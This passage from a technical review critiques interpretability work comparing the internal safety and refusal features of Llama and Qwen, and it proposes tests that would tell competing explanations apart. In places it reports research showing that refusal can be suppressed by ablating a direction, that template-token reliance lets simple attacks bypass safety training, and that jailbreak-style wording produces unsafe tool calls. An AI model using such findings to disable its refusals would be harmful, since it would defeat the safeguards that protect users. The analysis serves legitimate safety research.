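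In describing their method, Jiralerspong and Bricken do not say whether they put the conversations into a chat template. Their alignment results suggest that they did not use each model's standard template. If they had, the alignment algorithm should have failed at the start of nearly every conversation, because Llama's template opens with a system message containing dates, which Qwen's lacks. Its 99.2% success rate suggests that they used plain text or a simpler format.

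Either way, the diff probably contains little or nothing from the special tokens just before a reply. If no template was used, the crosscoder may also have learned from activations in which part of the normal refusal process was absent, because chat models refuse less often when the tokens after the instruction are missing. Both points are inferences from the published procedure, and nobody has tested how much either affects the list of exclusive features.

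Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, argue that chat models base their safety decisions too heavily on information gathered in the template tokens between the instruction and the reply. They see this as a key reason fairly simple attacks can get past safety training. Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, and one of the main aspects of chat behaviour that the chat-only features revealed was the role of template tokens.

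Kissane and colleagues faced a related choice in the earlier Gemma diff. They suspected that some features specific to the chat model would be active mostly on template tokens, but they avoided using the template for the chat model alone because the two models would then have received different text before each message. Two chat models from different developers normally use different templates, and a method that requires matching text will tend to leave out the parts that differ.

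Despite the omission, the diff can still find features that affect refusal. Using the same alignment algorithm, it found the copyright feature in GPT-OSS, which clearly influences refusals. That feature is most active on text about copyright and on passages where a model discusses copyrighted material, so ordinary words were enough to reveal it. Its steering effect does not show where the decision to refuse normally occurs in GPT-OSS, because Jiralerspong and Bricken added the feature's direction at every token.

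### One layer from each model

The diff also samples each model at a single depth. For Llama and Qwen, Jiralerspong and Bricken specify only "middle layers". In the second comparison, they used layer 12 of 24 in GPT-OSS and layer 16 of 36 in the DeepSeek model, about 50% and 44% of the way through. Even at the same relative depth, two models may be at different stages of processing.

Suppose model A has finished forming a concept by the layer that the diff samples, where it has strength 1. Model B forms the same concept gradually, adding 0.1 at each layer from 11 to 20. If decoder lengths follow these strengths, the result depends on which of B's layers the researchers choose:

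| Layer sampled in model B | Strength in B | Model A's relative decoder norm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 0.2 | 0.83 |
| 16 | 0.6 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.50 |

At layer 12, the feature would just reach the cut-off that Minder and colleagues use for exclusive features. At layer 20 it would be fully shared, although neither model has changed.

A Dedicated Feature Crosscoder fixes the norms in advance, but the choice of layer still affects whether a concept gets a shared feature or one reserved for a single model. Each time the concept appears, a perfect feature for it removes a squared error of 1 in model A. With model B sampled at layer 12, sharing the feature removes only another 0.2² = 0.04, so a feature reserved for A is almost as useful as a shared one. At layer 20, sharing would double the total squared error removed.

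A diff taken at the middle layer is more likely to miss concepts that form late than concepts that form early. An early concept stays in the residual stream unless later layers cancel it, whereas a late concept has not yet formed at the middle layer. This follows from how transformers work, but how often it happens in Llama or Qwen is unknown.

Some concepts may be spread across several layers. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model with more layers than a computation needs could split the work between two layers in parallel. The full feature would then exist only in the two layers combined. They designed the crosscoder to read several layers at once partly to handle this situation, but the Llama and Qwen diff did not use that option.

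Some evidence suggests that safety processing takes place over several layers. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) describes earlier work by Zhou and colleagues in which models distinguished malicious requests in early layers, associated them with emotional content in intermediate layers, and shaped the wording of a refusal in later ones. If one model goes through these stages in earlier layers than the other, a comparison of their middle layers could match recognition in one with the start of a refusal in the other. The work supports a sequence within a model, but it is not evidence that the stages occur at different layers in Llama and Qwen.

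The experiments on harmfulness and refusal give a reason not to rely too much on depth. Zhao and colleagues averaged their measurements over the middle layers and could detect harmfulness at the end of the instruction in all the models they tested. A middle-layer diff of Llama and Qwen would therefore probably include a broad distinction between harmful and harmless requests in both models. A narrower concept, such as instructions for making explosives, could still form at different depths.

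## Refusal spread over several directions and components

Jiralerspong and Bricken tentatively suggest that safety features appear exclusive to one model when both refuse because one model may use a single feature where the other uses many. This could happen even if a diff sampled Llama and Qwen at matching stages of processing. The explanation is plausible, but refusal can be spread out in several ways, and only some of them would make a feature look exclusive.

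### One feature or five

Suppose a model refuses whenever its features' contributions add up to more than 0.5. In model A, one feature contributes 1.0. In model B, five features contribute 0.2 each. Both models reach a score of 1.0 and refuse, but they respond differently when researchers remove features:

| Features removed | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0, refuses | 1.0, refuses |
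| One | 0, answers | 0.8, refuses |
| Two | – | 0.6, refuses |
| Three | – | 0.4, answers |

Someone who removed one feature at a time and read only the answers would find a refusal feature in A and none in B. Measuring the score would show that each of B's features has a small effect.

A behaviour can be distributed over features, directions, layers or components, which are the MLPs and attention heads. Attention heads are the units within a layer's attention that each separately move information between tokens. A behaviour can be distributed at one of these levels and concentrated at another. For example, B's five features might all push the activation along the same direction later in the model. Ablating that direction would then reduce the score from 1.0 to 0, even though removing any single feature leaves it at 0.8. The number of features also depends on the dictionary, since two dictionaries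 can divide the same concept differently.

Spreading refusal over several directions in B does not by itself make A's feature exclusive. Suppose B's five features have perpendicular directions of length 0.2 and are always active together. Their sum is a single direction of length √5 × 0.2 ≈ 0.45, which a crosscoder could pair with A's direction of length 1 in one feature. That feature's relative decoder norm for A would be 1 / 1.45 ≈ 0.69, just below even the loose cut-off of 0.7 used in some of the earlier comparisons.

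The conjecture is more plausible if the parts also have other uses. In the earlier explosives example, Qwen has one feature for instructions on making explosives, while Llama combines features for chemistry, weapons and step-by-step instructions. Each of Llama's three features is useful on many other texts, so the dictionary is likely to include all three. Together they account for Llama's activation on a request about explosives. A separate explosives feature would then improve only Qwen's reconstruction, so it could easily end up in Qwen's partition.

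### Spare parts

Redundancy differs from distribution, although the two can look the same in a simple test. Suppose model C has one feature that contributes 1.0 to the refusal score and a backup that contributes 1.0 only when the first is removed. Removing either one leaves the score at 1.0, and removing both reduces it to 0.

Models B and C both keep refusing after losing any one feature. In B, all five features contribute 0.2 each on an ordinary request, and the remaining four stay at 0.2 when one is removed. In C, the backup feature contributes nothing on an ordinary request but rises to 1.0 when the feature it backs up is removed.

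Language models show both patterns on tasks other than refusal. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work on the "Hydra effect", in which some attention heads increase their contribution after researchers disable more important ones. It also describes a study of Llama 2 7B in which several parallel pathways supplied the same answer during step-by-step reasoning, each drawing on a different part of the text. These pathways resemble model B because they are all active before anyone intervenes.

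### Clocks and pizzas

The conjecture assumes that two networks can learn the same behaviour in different ways. Researchers have studied this most closely in networks small enough to reverse-engineer. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained such networks on addition modulo 59. Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour clock.

The networks learned to place the numbers around circles. On a circle with spacing $k$, the number $a$ sits at the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/p$ and $p$ is the number of hours. Zhong and colleagues described two ways to get from the positions of $a$ and $b$ to a score for each possible answer $c$:

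$$Q_{\text{clock}}(c) = \cos\left(w(a+b-c)\right)$$

$$Q_{\text{pizza}}(c) = \left|\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos\left(w(a+b-c)\right)$$

The clock method adds the two angles, which requires multiplying parts of the two inputs. The pizza method takes the midpoint between the two numbers and finds which slice of the circle it falls in. This requires only absolute values, which are easier for a simple network to compute. Both methods normally give the correct answer the highest score.

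Because of its extra factor, the pizza formula can't distinguish between answers for some pairs of numbers. On a 12-hour circle with $k = 1$, the numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre. The factor is then $\cos(\pi/2) = 0$, and every answer scores zero. The same happens for 2 and 8, although their sum is different.

One network that seemed to use the pizza method used several circles with different spacings, which compensated for each other's errors. It gave the right answer 32.8% of the time with only one circle and 91.4% of the time with three. The implementation was clearly distributed, because no single circle was enough.

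Modular addition is one of the simplest group operations, which are rules for combining two elements into a third. Applying one reordering of a list after another is also a group operation. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai and colleagues (2023) studied networks trained on such operations. According to *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), Chughtai and colleagues claimed that the clock-like algorithm generalised to all of these operations. Zhong and colleagues' results suggested instead that networks could solve even modular addition in more than one way.

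*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) later disputed that, reporting that neurons in both kinds of network carry out the same abstract algorithm despite low-level differences. The algorithm is an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after division by several smaller numbers.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues reanalyzed the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. They grouped all the neurons that used the same circle and looked at the shape of their joint activity, rather than examining neurons one by one. In both the supposed clock network and the pizza network, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation, and the points formed the filled disc that the pizza method predicts. The clock network's activity also depended on the distance between the two inputs,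 which Zhong and colleagues had treated as a sign of the pizza method.

One design produced a different shape. When a network received the two numbers' representations side by side instead of added together, its activity filled four dimensions about equally and formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Projecting such a torus onto two dimensions gives a disc, so whether the two shapes are different solutions or versions of the same one is partly a matter of definition.

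In this dispute, researchers who compared details found two algorithms, while those who compared groups of neurons in the same networks found one. A diff of Llama and Qwen compares individual dictionary features, so it could also report a difference that disappears when features are compared in groups.

### Circuits that differ on paper

In larger models, researchers look for circuits, which are small sets of components and connections that preserve most of a model's performance on a task when everything else is disabled. Two studies from 2026 reach conflicting conclusions about what it means when a search finds different circuits for the same task.

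Bayat Makou and colleagues used a copying task in which a model reads a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, and has to continue with D. They kept the task fixed but varied how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They extracted 75 circuits across five Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

The circuits found for rare and common words differed, but this did not show that the model had a specialised mechanism for each. Connections found in only one frequency band's circuit also helped with the other bands, and repeating the search within one band also produced different circuits. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

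Redundancy could explain this. If two connections can stand in for each other, a search that removes connections one at a time can discard either, and a slight change in the input may determine which one it keeps. Bayat Makou and colleagues call the result "phantom specialization". Their tests could also detect a real difference. When they trained small transformers to follow two rules that relied on different components, the circuits differed both in structure and in what they could do.

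Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, emphasise the opposite risk, that one circuit can conceal several mechanisms. One of their models was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the Llama model in the diff. They measured how much of the full model's performance a circuit $C$ preserves:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

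Here $m$ measures how strongly the model prefers the correct answer, $G$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every circuit component disabled. A score of 1 matches the full model, and 0 is no better than the disabled one.

In Llama, a circuit for addition scored 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on a task about which object is in which box. A circuit extracted from a mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task, mostly because it combined parts of the circuits for the individual tasks. Only 2% of its connections appeared in neither of those circuits.

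Rai and colleagues then compared variants of the same task, such as sentences with two people and sentences with three. For each pair of variants, they tested whether the circuit for one also worked on the other:

| Model | Works in both directions | Works in one direction | Works in neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26 | 37 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14 | 43 | 3 |

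Only the seven pairs in the last column are strong evidence of separate mechanisms. When a circuit works in only one direction, one mechanism may include the other. The counts are also a poor basis for comparing Llama with Qwen because their task sets were not identical.

The studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Rai and colleagues changed the wording, complexity or subject of a task, which could easily require different processing, while Bayat Makou and colleagues changed only how common the words were. Both studies relied on whether circuits transfer, and both found that structural overlap was a poor guide to transfer. Rai and colleagues found a median overlap of 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions and 0.55 for pairs that transferred in only one.

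Neither study examined refusal, and both compared circuits within a single model. Nobody can run a Llama circuit inside Qwen, so this kind of transfer test does not directly apply to the diff. The results still complicate the conjecture, because if Llama uses different mechanisms for requests about hacking and violence, it has no single refusal mechanism to compare with Qwen's.

### From a single direction to cones

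*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) provided early evidence that refusal was highly concentrated. It found that ablating one direction in a chat model's residual stream suppressed refusals, while adding it made the model refuse harmless requests. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger et al., 2025) found multi-dimensional cones of directions that control refusal.

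A cone contains every combination of a few basis directions with weights of zero or more. If the basis directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone includes (0.6, 0.8) but not (−0.6, 0.8). When refusal has such a cone, finding one direction that controls it does not rule out others. Researchers comparing two models could find different parts of similar cones and mistake this for a difference between the models.

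Even a single effective direction would not settle the conjecture, because many features could contribute to that direction, just as the five features in model B could all push the activation the same way. For example, Galichin and colleagues' weighted combination of 64 dictionary features only partly matched the refusal direction in Gemma 2 2B.

Jiralerspong and Bricken found a similar result for other behaviours in their diff of Llama and Qwen. They derived directions in Llama for sycophantic, "evil" and hallucinating behaviour without using the crosscoder, then searched its dictionary of 131,072 features for the one most similar to each direction. The highest cosine similarities were 0.38, 0.35 and 0.26, so no single feature accounted for more than about 14% of a direction's squared length (0.38² ≈ 0.14).

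Yet when Jiralerspong and Bricken translated the sycophantic direction into Qwen, as they had the "evil" one, it had a strikingly similar effect there. A behaviour can therefore correspond across the two models even when no single feature in the dictionary captures it. They do not report the same comparison for a refusal direction. The low similarities may also reflect the dictionary more than Llama itself.

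### One direction tested in five model families

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested the single-direction account in five families of models. They calculated a direction from the difference between harmful and harmless requests, then measured refusals before and after removing it. In a separate test, they added it on harmless requests, which the models had almost never refused:

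| Model | Refusals of harmful requests | After removing the direction | Refusals of harmless requests after adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-R-7B | 68% | 33% | 41% |
| Mistral-7B | 49% | 33% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 71% | 59% | 24% |
| Qwen3-14B | 78% | 94% | 33% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 66% | 100% | 1% |

Removing a single direction lowered the refusal rate substantially in Command-R and less in Mistral and Llama, but raised it in Qwen and Gemma. If one direction controlled refusal in every model, the rate should have fallen in all of them. Adding the direction made Qwen and Llama refuse some harmless requests. It had a similar effect in Command-R, but half of that model's outputs were unusable.

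The measurements are not good enough to show that refusal is more distributed in Qwen than in Llama. Removing a refusal direction should barely change a model's predictions on harmless requests. Arditi and colleagues required the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the direction to stay below 0.1. The value was 0.04 for Command-R, 0.28 for Llama, 1.59 for Qwen and 11.34 for Gemma, so only Command-R's direction met the requirement. The extra refusals in Qwen and Gemma may be a side effect of disrupting the model.

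The result may depend on which layer the direction came from. Gupta and colleagues used the layer where harmful and harmless requests differed most, which was more than 80% of the way through every model. Four of the 21 candidate layers in Qwen and 11 of the 41 in Llama would have passed the check on ordinary harmless requests. The direction may also mix harmfulness with refusal, which other experiments have separated.

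In Llama, removing a control direction that did not come from the contrast between harmful and harmless requests lowered refusals more than removing the chosen direction did. The modest drop from removing the chosen direction is therefore weak evidence that this direction normally produces Llama's refusals.

The study's main experiment gives a more useful comparison. Gupta and colleagues gave each model matching requests in three settings: as ordinary chat, with tools such as a bank transfer function, and with the same tools but more pressing, jailbreak-style wording. In chat, Qwen refused 75% of the harmful requests and Llama refused 76%. In the ordinary tool setting, Qwen made an unsafe tool call on 52% of the requests it had refused in chat, compared with 23% for Llama.

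Two models can therefore refuse at almost the same rate in one setting and behave quite differently in another. Different internal mechanisms could explain this, but so could different training in tool use. The wording of the requests also differed between the settings.

In all of the five models except Llama, the signal along the refusal direction was weaker when tools were available. When Gupta and colleagues restored the signal to its level in chat, 24% of Qwen's unsafe tool calls and 13% of Llama's became safe. In most of these cases, the model stopped calling a tool.

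Something other than the strength of this one direction must therefore affect most of the unsafe calls. Gupta and colleagues suggest that refusal may also depend on other directions, layers or token positions. Refusal would be distributed in each of these cases, but the experiment cannot show which of them, if any, is responsible.

### Which heads contribute

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, looked for the components behind refusal. They compared two reasons for declining a request. A model might decline to give a fictional character's phone number because the number doesn't exist, or a private person's number because sharing it would be wrong. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to generate candidate prompts, then filtered them to 213 sets of four. Each set contained one request of each kind and a closely matched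 harmless version of each request.

For both kinds of refusal, they calculated the average difference in activation between the refused requests and their harmless versions. The two resulting directions were similar in Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most. Son and colleagues also report that each direction has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 on the line halfway between them. This sounds like stronger agreement, but it follows from the same cosines:

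$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + 0.79}{2}} \approx 0.95$$

Even two perpendicular directions would each have a projection of 0.71 on the line halfway between them.

The shared part promoted words such as "sorry". The parts specific to each kind of refusal became distinct mainly in the last layers, where one promoted words about uncertainty and the other promoted words about law and privacy. Son and colleagues conclude that models first produce a general refusal signal and then add the specific reason, which would mean that refusal is distributed across layers.

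They then ranked attention heads by their contribution to the shared direction, using versions of the three models that they had trained further to refuse in both kinds of case. The top five heads were concentrated in the last fifth of the layers in Llama and Qwen, but spread from about 12% to 60% of the way through the layers in Gemma.

In all three models, disabling these five heads weakened the shared signal more than disabling random heads did. Son and colleagues measured the signal here, not whether the models still refused, and they say the heads are not a complete circuit. Their ranking counts only what a head adds directly to the shared direction, so a head that influences refusal through later components could be important and still rank low.

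This is the closest published comparison of where refusal arises in the Llama and Qwen families, and it does not favour the conjecture. The Llama and Qwen models resembled each other, and Gemma had the more distributed pattern. However, all three models went through the same extra refusal training, which may have made Llama and Qwen more alike.

Steering with the refusal directions had its largest effect in Llama, a moderate effect in Qwen and a small one in Gemma. Son and colleagues suggest that the directions may capture less of what matters for refusal in Gemma. Differences in activation scale could also explain the result. Son and colleagues added directions of length 1 at strengths of up to 20, and the same strength can be a large change in one model and a tiny one in another. In Gupta and colleagues' models, the gap between harmful and harmless requests along the refusal direction ranged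 from about 7 in Mistral to about 18,500 in Gemma 3.

If the Llama and Qwen models being compared resemble those that Son and colleagues studied, their middle layers may contain the information that leads to a refusal but not the contribution of the late heads, which a diff of those layers would then miss.

*Universal Refusal Circuits Across LLMs* (Cristofano, 2026) provides broader evidence against large differences between models. It reports that refusal representations correspond across several architectures, including Qwen models but not Llama. Such a correspondence would not rule out the conjecture, because two models with matching refusal directions could still use different numbers of features to activate them.

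### The case for Llama and Qwen

The evidence supports the idea that refusal can depend on several parts of a model at once. In larger or older relatives of the two compared models, several attention heads contribute to the refusal signal, and restoring one direction reverses only a minority of unsafe tool calls. Work on small networks makes it plausible that separately trained models could differ in how they implement refusal, although the best-known example from that work is now disputed.

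No good evidence supports the comparative part of the conjecture, that refusal is more concentrated in one model than in the other. The study of attention heads found similar patterns in Llama and Qwen. The ablation results differ between the two families, but neither direction passed the validity check.

Comparing refusal as a whole could not show whether the conjecture is right. The diff assigned safety features to each model's exclusive partition, so the conjecture can explain them only if Llama concentrates refusal of some subjects that Qwen distributes, and Qwen concentrates others. For example, Qwen might have a dedicated feature for explosives instructions, while Llama has one for hate speech. The refusal studies would miss this pattern because they pooled many kinds of harmful request.

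None of these studies measured how many features Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen3-8B needs to refuse a request on a particular subject, or whether either model has backups for those features. If Qwen's explosives feature only helps the model process chemistry text and plays no part in refusals, the way Llama distributes the same information would not help explain why both models refuse.

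## Tests that tell the explanations apart

A diff can assign a violence feature to one model for at least six reasons, and most look the same in the decoder weights. If the two models refuse alike, researchers need further experiments to find out which reason applies. Jiralerspong and Bricken ran one such experiment, which they call the exclusivity score, on features from their diff.

### The exclusivity score

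If a feature is truly exclusive, its direction should have no comparable effect in the other model, even after researchers translate it into that model's coordinates. The test has four steps:

1. Jiralerspong and Bricken train a stitching map between the two models' residual streams, independently of the crosscoder.
2. They use the map to translate the feature's direction.
3. They steer the first model with the original direction and the second with the translated one. They use three open prompts ("What's on your mind?", "What do you want to talk about?" and "Tell me something") and 11 strengths, from 0 to 10.
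4. Claude rates the similarity of the two models' behaviour from 1 (completely different) to 5 (nearly identical).

The score is then

$$\text{exclusivity} = 6 - \text{similarity}$$

Their instructions tell Claude to ignore gibberish and compare only the subjects that steering brings up. They published five examples, each translated from Llama to Qwen:

| Feature | Steered Llama talks about | Steered Qwen talks about | Similarity | Exclusivity |
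|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floating islands | Floating islands | "The user", repeatedly | 1 | 5 |
| Question-and-answer dialogue | Whether it is functioning | Being an AI assistant, then users and systems | 2 | 4 |
| Punctuation and repetition | Repetition and sequences | The previous sentence | 3 | 3 |
| 3D vectors | Planes, scalars and vectors | Vectors and coordinates | 4 | 2 |
| Legal time limits and problems | Problems | Problems | 5 | 1 |

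Qwen very likely has some representation of floating islands, yet the feature for them received the top score. So did the features for hiking trails, the Django toolkit, the phrase "building materials" and traditional marriage customs.

The design of the test makes such results likely. Jiralerspong and Bricken drop features that have no clear effect in the first model, but they don't require a clear effect in the second. If the translation fails, Qwen may produce nonsense. Claude then finds no common subject, and the feature scores 5. A feature also scores 5 if Qwen lacks the concept, so the score can't distinguish a missing concept from a bad translation.

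The high steering strengths, up to ten times the feature's highest activation in the training data, make this worse. In the floating islands example, Llama still answered normally at strength 3. At strength 5 it described itself as a floating island resort, and by 7 its sentences had broken down. Claude had to compare the two models at strengths where neither worked normally.

A low exclusivity score is more informative than a high one. If the translated direction makes Qwen talk about the same subject, Qwen probably has a counterpart and the exclusive label is probably false. This inference still requires a careful comparison. In the last example, Claude's rating is based partly on Qwen's repeated offers to help with problems, although any assistant makes such offers. In the published answers, steered Qwen uses the word "problem" only at strength 7, where its sentences are no longer coherent.

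The open prompts also show what a model talks about, not whether it refuses. A hacking feature could make both models talk about hacking but contribute to refusals in only one.

### A bias added to every direction

The stitching map translates an activation by multiplying it by a matrix $W$ and adding a fixed vector $b$, the bias. Jiralerspong and Bricken's printed formula translates a feature's direction in the same way:

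$$d^{\text{target}} = W d^{\text{source}} + b$$

This is a mistake if the code does the same. A direction describes a change from one activation to another, so the bias should cancel:

$$\left[W(a + d) + b\right] - \left[Wa + b\right] = Wd$$

Suppose $W$ maps two opposite directions to (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the bias is (0, 2). Adding the bias gives (1, 2) and (−1, 2). This raises the cosine similarity between the two translations from −1 to 0.6, and each now has a similarity of only 0.45 to its correct translation, the one without the bias. A large bias would push Qwen in much the same direction whatever the feature, which could make shared features look exclusive.

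Three of the five published examples fit this pattern. For the floating islands, dialogue and legal features, Qwen drifted into repeating phrases about "the user". This is only suggestive, because Qwen might do the same under any strong steering.

The effect of the bias also depends on whether the direction is scaled before or after translation. Jiralerspong and Bricken scale directions by the feature's maximum activation, typically about 15. Scaling before translation gives $15Wd + b$, while scaling afterwards gives $15Wd + 15b$, which makes the bias term 15 times as large.

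The printed formula may not match the program that produced the scores, so the first step is to check the code. Researchers could also easily repeat the test with $W$ alone, or steer Qwen with $b$ alone and see whether its output mentions "the user".

### What a stitching map can carry

The stitching method comes from Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*. They leave out the bias when they translate directions. They train two maps together, $T_\uparrow$ from a smaller model A to a larger model B and $T_\downarrow$ back again, by minimising

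$$\lVert T_\uparrow a^A - a^B\rVert^2 + \lVert T_\downarrow a^B - a^A\rVert^2 + \alpha\left(\lVert T_\downarrow T_\uparrow a^A - a^A\rVert^2 + \lVert T_\uparrow T_\downarrow a^B - a^B\rVert^2\right)$$

The terms multiplied by $\alpha$ penalise maps that don't return an activation to where it started.

To test the maps, they ran the early layers of one model, translated the activation, and let the other model finish the computation. The error in predicting the next token rose by these amounts, relative to the model that finished:

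| Models | From small to large | From large to small |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 27% | 17% |
| GPT-2 Small and Medium | 11% | 9.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 39% | 8.3% |

A simple map can therefore carry much of what one model represents into another, but it loses some information even when the models share a family and a tokenizer.

Some concepts lose more in translation between models than others. Chen and colleagues translated directions that make Gemma answer in a particular language. For some languages, the translated direction worked about as well as one calculated in the receiving model, while for others it hardly worked, and it tended to work better for more common languages. In GPT-2, features that responded to sentence structure transferred fairly consistently, while features that responded to meaning tended to transfer either well or badly.

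Safety features respond to meaning, and many concern subjects that are rare in ordinary text. Translation between the models may therefore be especially likely to fail for these features, even when the other model has the concept.

Llama and Qwen come from different families, and Chen and colleagues did not test cross-family pairs. *Characterizing Linear Alignment Across Language Models* (2026) reports that linear maps between independently trained models sometimes work well enough for text generation. Because they don't always, it makes sense to measure the quality of the map for each pair.

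The exclusivity score also needs calibrating on features that a diff assigns to the shared partition. If many of those score 4 or 5, a high score is weak evidence that a feature is exclusive.

### A linear probe in the other model

No published study appears to have run the remaining tests on the exclusive safety features in Llama and Qwen, though a few have run parts of them on other features or models.

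A linear probe is the cheapest. It is a simple formula trained to read one quantity from a model's activations. Suppose a diff assigns feature $i$ to Qwen. On every token, the crosscoder gives the feature an activation $f_i(x)$. Researchers can train a probe to predict this number from Llama's activation on the same text:

$$\hat f_i(x) = w \cdot a^{\text{Llama}}(x) + c$$

They then measure how much of the feature's activity the probe explains on new text:

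$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_x \left(f_i(x) - \hat f_i(x)\right)^2}{\sum_x f_i(x)^2}$$

A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting zero everywhere scores 0. This tests directly whether the feature has a linear counterpart in Llama, without relying on Claude's label.

The probe must be tested on new text. A linear probe on 4,096 numbers can normally fit even arbitrary labels on up to 4,097 training examples, so success on the training text does not show that it has found a real pattern.

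Three comparisons help interpret the Llama probe's result. A probe trained on shuffled activations should explain nothing. A probe on Qwen's own activations gives a realistic ceiling, since even there a linear formula won't reproduce the feature exactly. A predictor given only the words present shows how much of the result comes from obvious vocabulary such as "knife" or "malware". If Llama's probe comes close to Qwen's and clearly beats the word-only predictor, Llama probably represents the concept.

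A probe can succeed where a stitching map fails because researchers train the probe to detect one feature. A stitching map minimises the average error over all text, so a concept that appears on one token in 10,000 has very little influence on the map.

A failed probe is harder to interpret, because Llama may represent the concept non-linearly or at another layer. Probing every layer takes little compute and would show whether the concept forms earlier or later. A successful probe shows only that the information is present, and that information may not affect whether Llama refuses.

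### Why the map should be simple

Researchers could replace the linear probe with a large neural network, which would find concepts that a linear probe misses. But a sufficiently flexible network could also compute a concept that Llama does not represent. In the extreme case, it could recover the text from Llama's activations and classify the passage as violent or not, so its success would be weak evidence that Llama represents violence.

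This problem has a close counterpart in causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network implements a particular algorithm. Suppose the proposed algorithm for adding three numbers first calculates $x + y$, then adds $z$. Researchers look for a map that identifies the part of the network's activation holding $x + y$. They swap that part between two inputs and check whether the answer changes as it would under the algorithm. For the inputs 2 + 3 + 4 and 6 + 1 + 5, replacing the first partial sum, 5, with the second, 7, should change the first answer from 9 to 11.

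*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) applied this test with maps of varying complexity and found that, with flexible maps, a network could appear to match an algorithm even when the network couldn't do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained network, and their success roughly followed the network's performance. A match is therefore weak evidence about the network if researchers allow any map.

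A linear map is not a complete safeguard. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps can combine causally unrelated features that together imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. With a more flexible map, the study found a pathway in which the gender of a sentence's subject seemed to control whether the verb was singular or plural, even though gender doesn't determine this in English.

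A concept may be present in a form that no linear map can find, and *Parasite Features* recommends trying more flexible maps when simple ones fail. For a feature diff, it makes sense to start with a linear probe and make it more flexible in small steps. Researchers should run the same test on an untrained model at each step. If the probe also succeeds on the untrained model, its success on Llama is not evidence that Llama learned the concept.

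### A search for several features

A probe can combine all of Llama's activations, so it doesn't show how Llama's dictionary features divide the concept. To find out, researchers can look for a small set $S$ of Llama's features that together predict the exclusive Qwen feature:

$$\hat f_i(x) = \sum_{j \in S} w_j f_j(x)$$

In the earlier example, one model has a single violence feature and the other has three narrower ones. The assault feature alone explains 40% of the violence feature's activity. Adding the war feature raises this to 75%, and adding the domestic abuse feature raises it to 100%, so a search over sets of features would find an exact match.

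The search should include both Llama's exclusive features and the shared ones. But in a crosscoder, a shared feature depends on both models' activations, so Qwen's activations might trigger it. Researchers therefore have to calculate the candidate features from Llama's activations alone, or use a separate dictionary trained only on Llama.

In a tool-use experiment by Shportko and colleagues, the base model never chose a tool correctly. Steering 38 shared features in the trained model raised its rate of correct choices by 62.5 percentage points, almost as much as the 65 points obtained with one exclusive feature. Shared features can therefore carry an ability that only one of the two models has.

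Random sets of equally active features provide a control. Researchers should also choose the set on one part of the text and test it on another, because a search over many sets can find a good match by luck. Even 100 candidate features give about 75 million possible sets of five.

If one Llama feature predicts the Qwen feature well, the two are probably duplicates. If it takes several Llama features, the models or the dictionary may divide the concept differently. If the probe predicts the Qwen feature but no small set of Llama features does, the concept may lie in the part of Llama's activations that the dictionary failed to reconstruct. Latent Scaling is a way to look for such cases in related models.

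### New seeds, layers and partition sizes

Repeating the diff takes considerably more compute. Jiralerspong and Bricken needed about a day on one high-end graphics processor to train each crosscoder, and about a day on three such processors to collect the activations. The same activations work for a new random starting point (a seed) or a new partition size, but a different layer requires collecting new ones.

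A feature that changes partition between runs is suspect, but one that stays in the same partition may still be a false positive. Suppose the first run placed 251 shared concepts in Qwen's partition by chance, and each had an even chance of being placed there again in any other run. About 16 of them would be placed there in all of the next four runs, since 0.5⁴ × 251 ≈ 16. Researchers also need to match features across runs by their activations, because different features can have similar labels.

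Changing the number of places reserved for exclusive features tests whether shared concepts are filling spare ones. A feature that moves to the shared partition when the reserved share falls from 5% to 1% may be a shared concept, although a real difference could also lose its place. Varying the size of the whole dictionary is also useful, because in artificial data Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive features stopped being unusually active when the dictionary had plenty of room.

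Another option is to penalize exclusive features during training. Shportko and colleagues measured how much passing the trained model's activations through a crosscoder improved its choice of tools. With 5% partitions, adding a small penalty on exclusive features reduced the average gain from 34.8 to 25.8 percentage points. With 10% partitions, the gain fell from 35.2 to 32.0 points, a small drop compared with the variation between their crosscoders.

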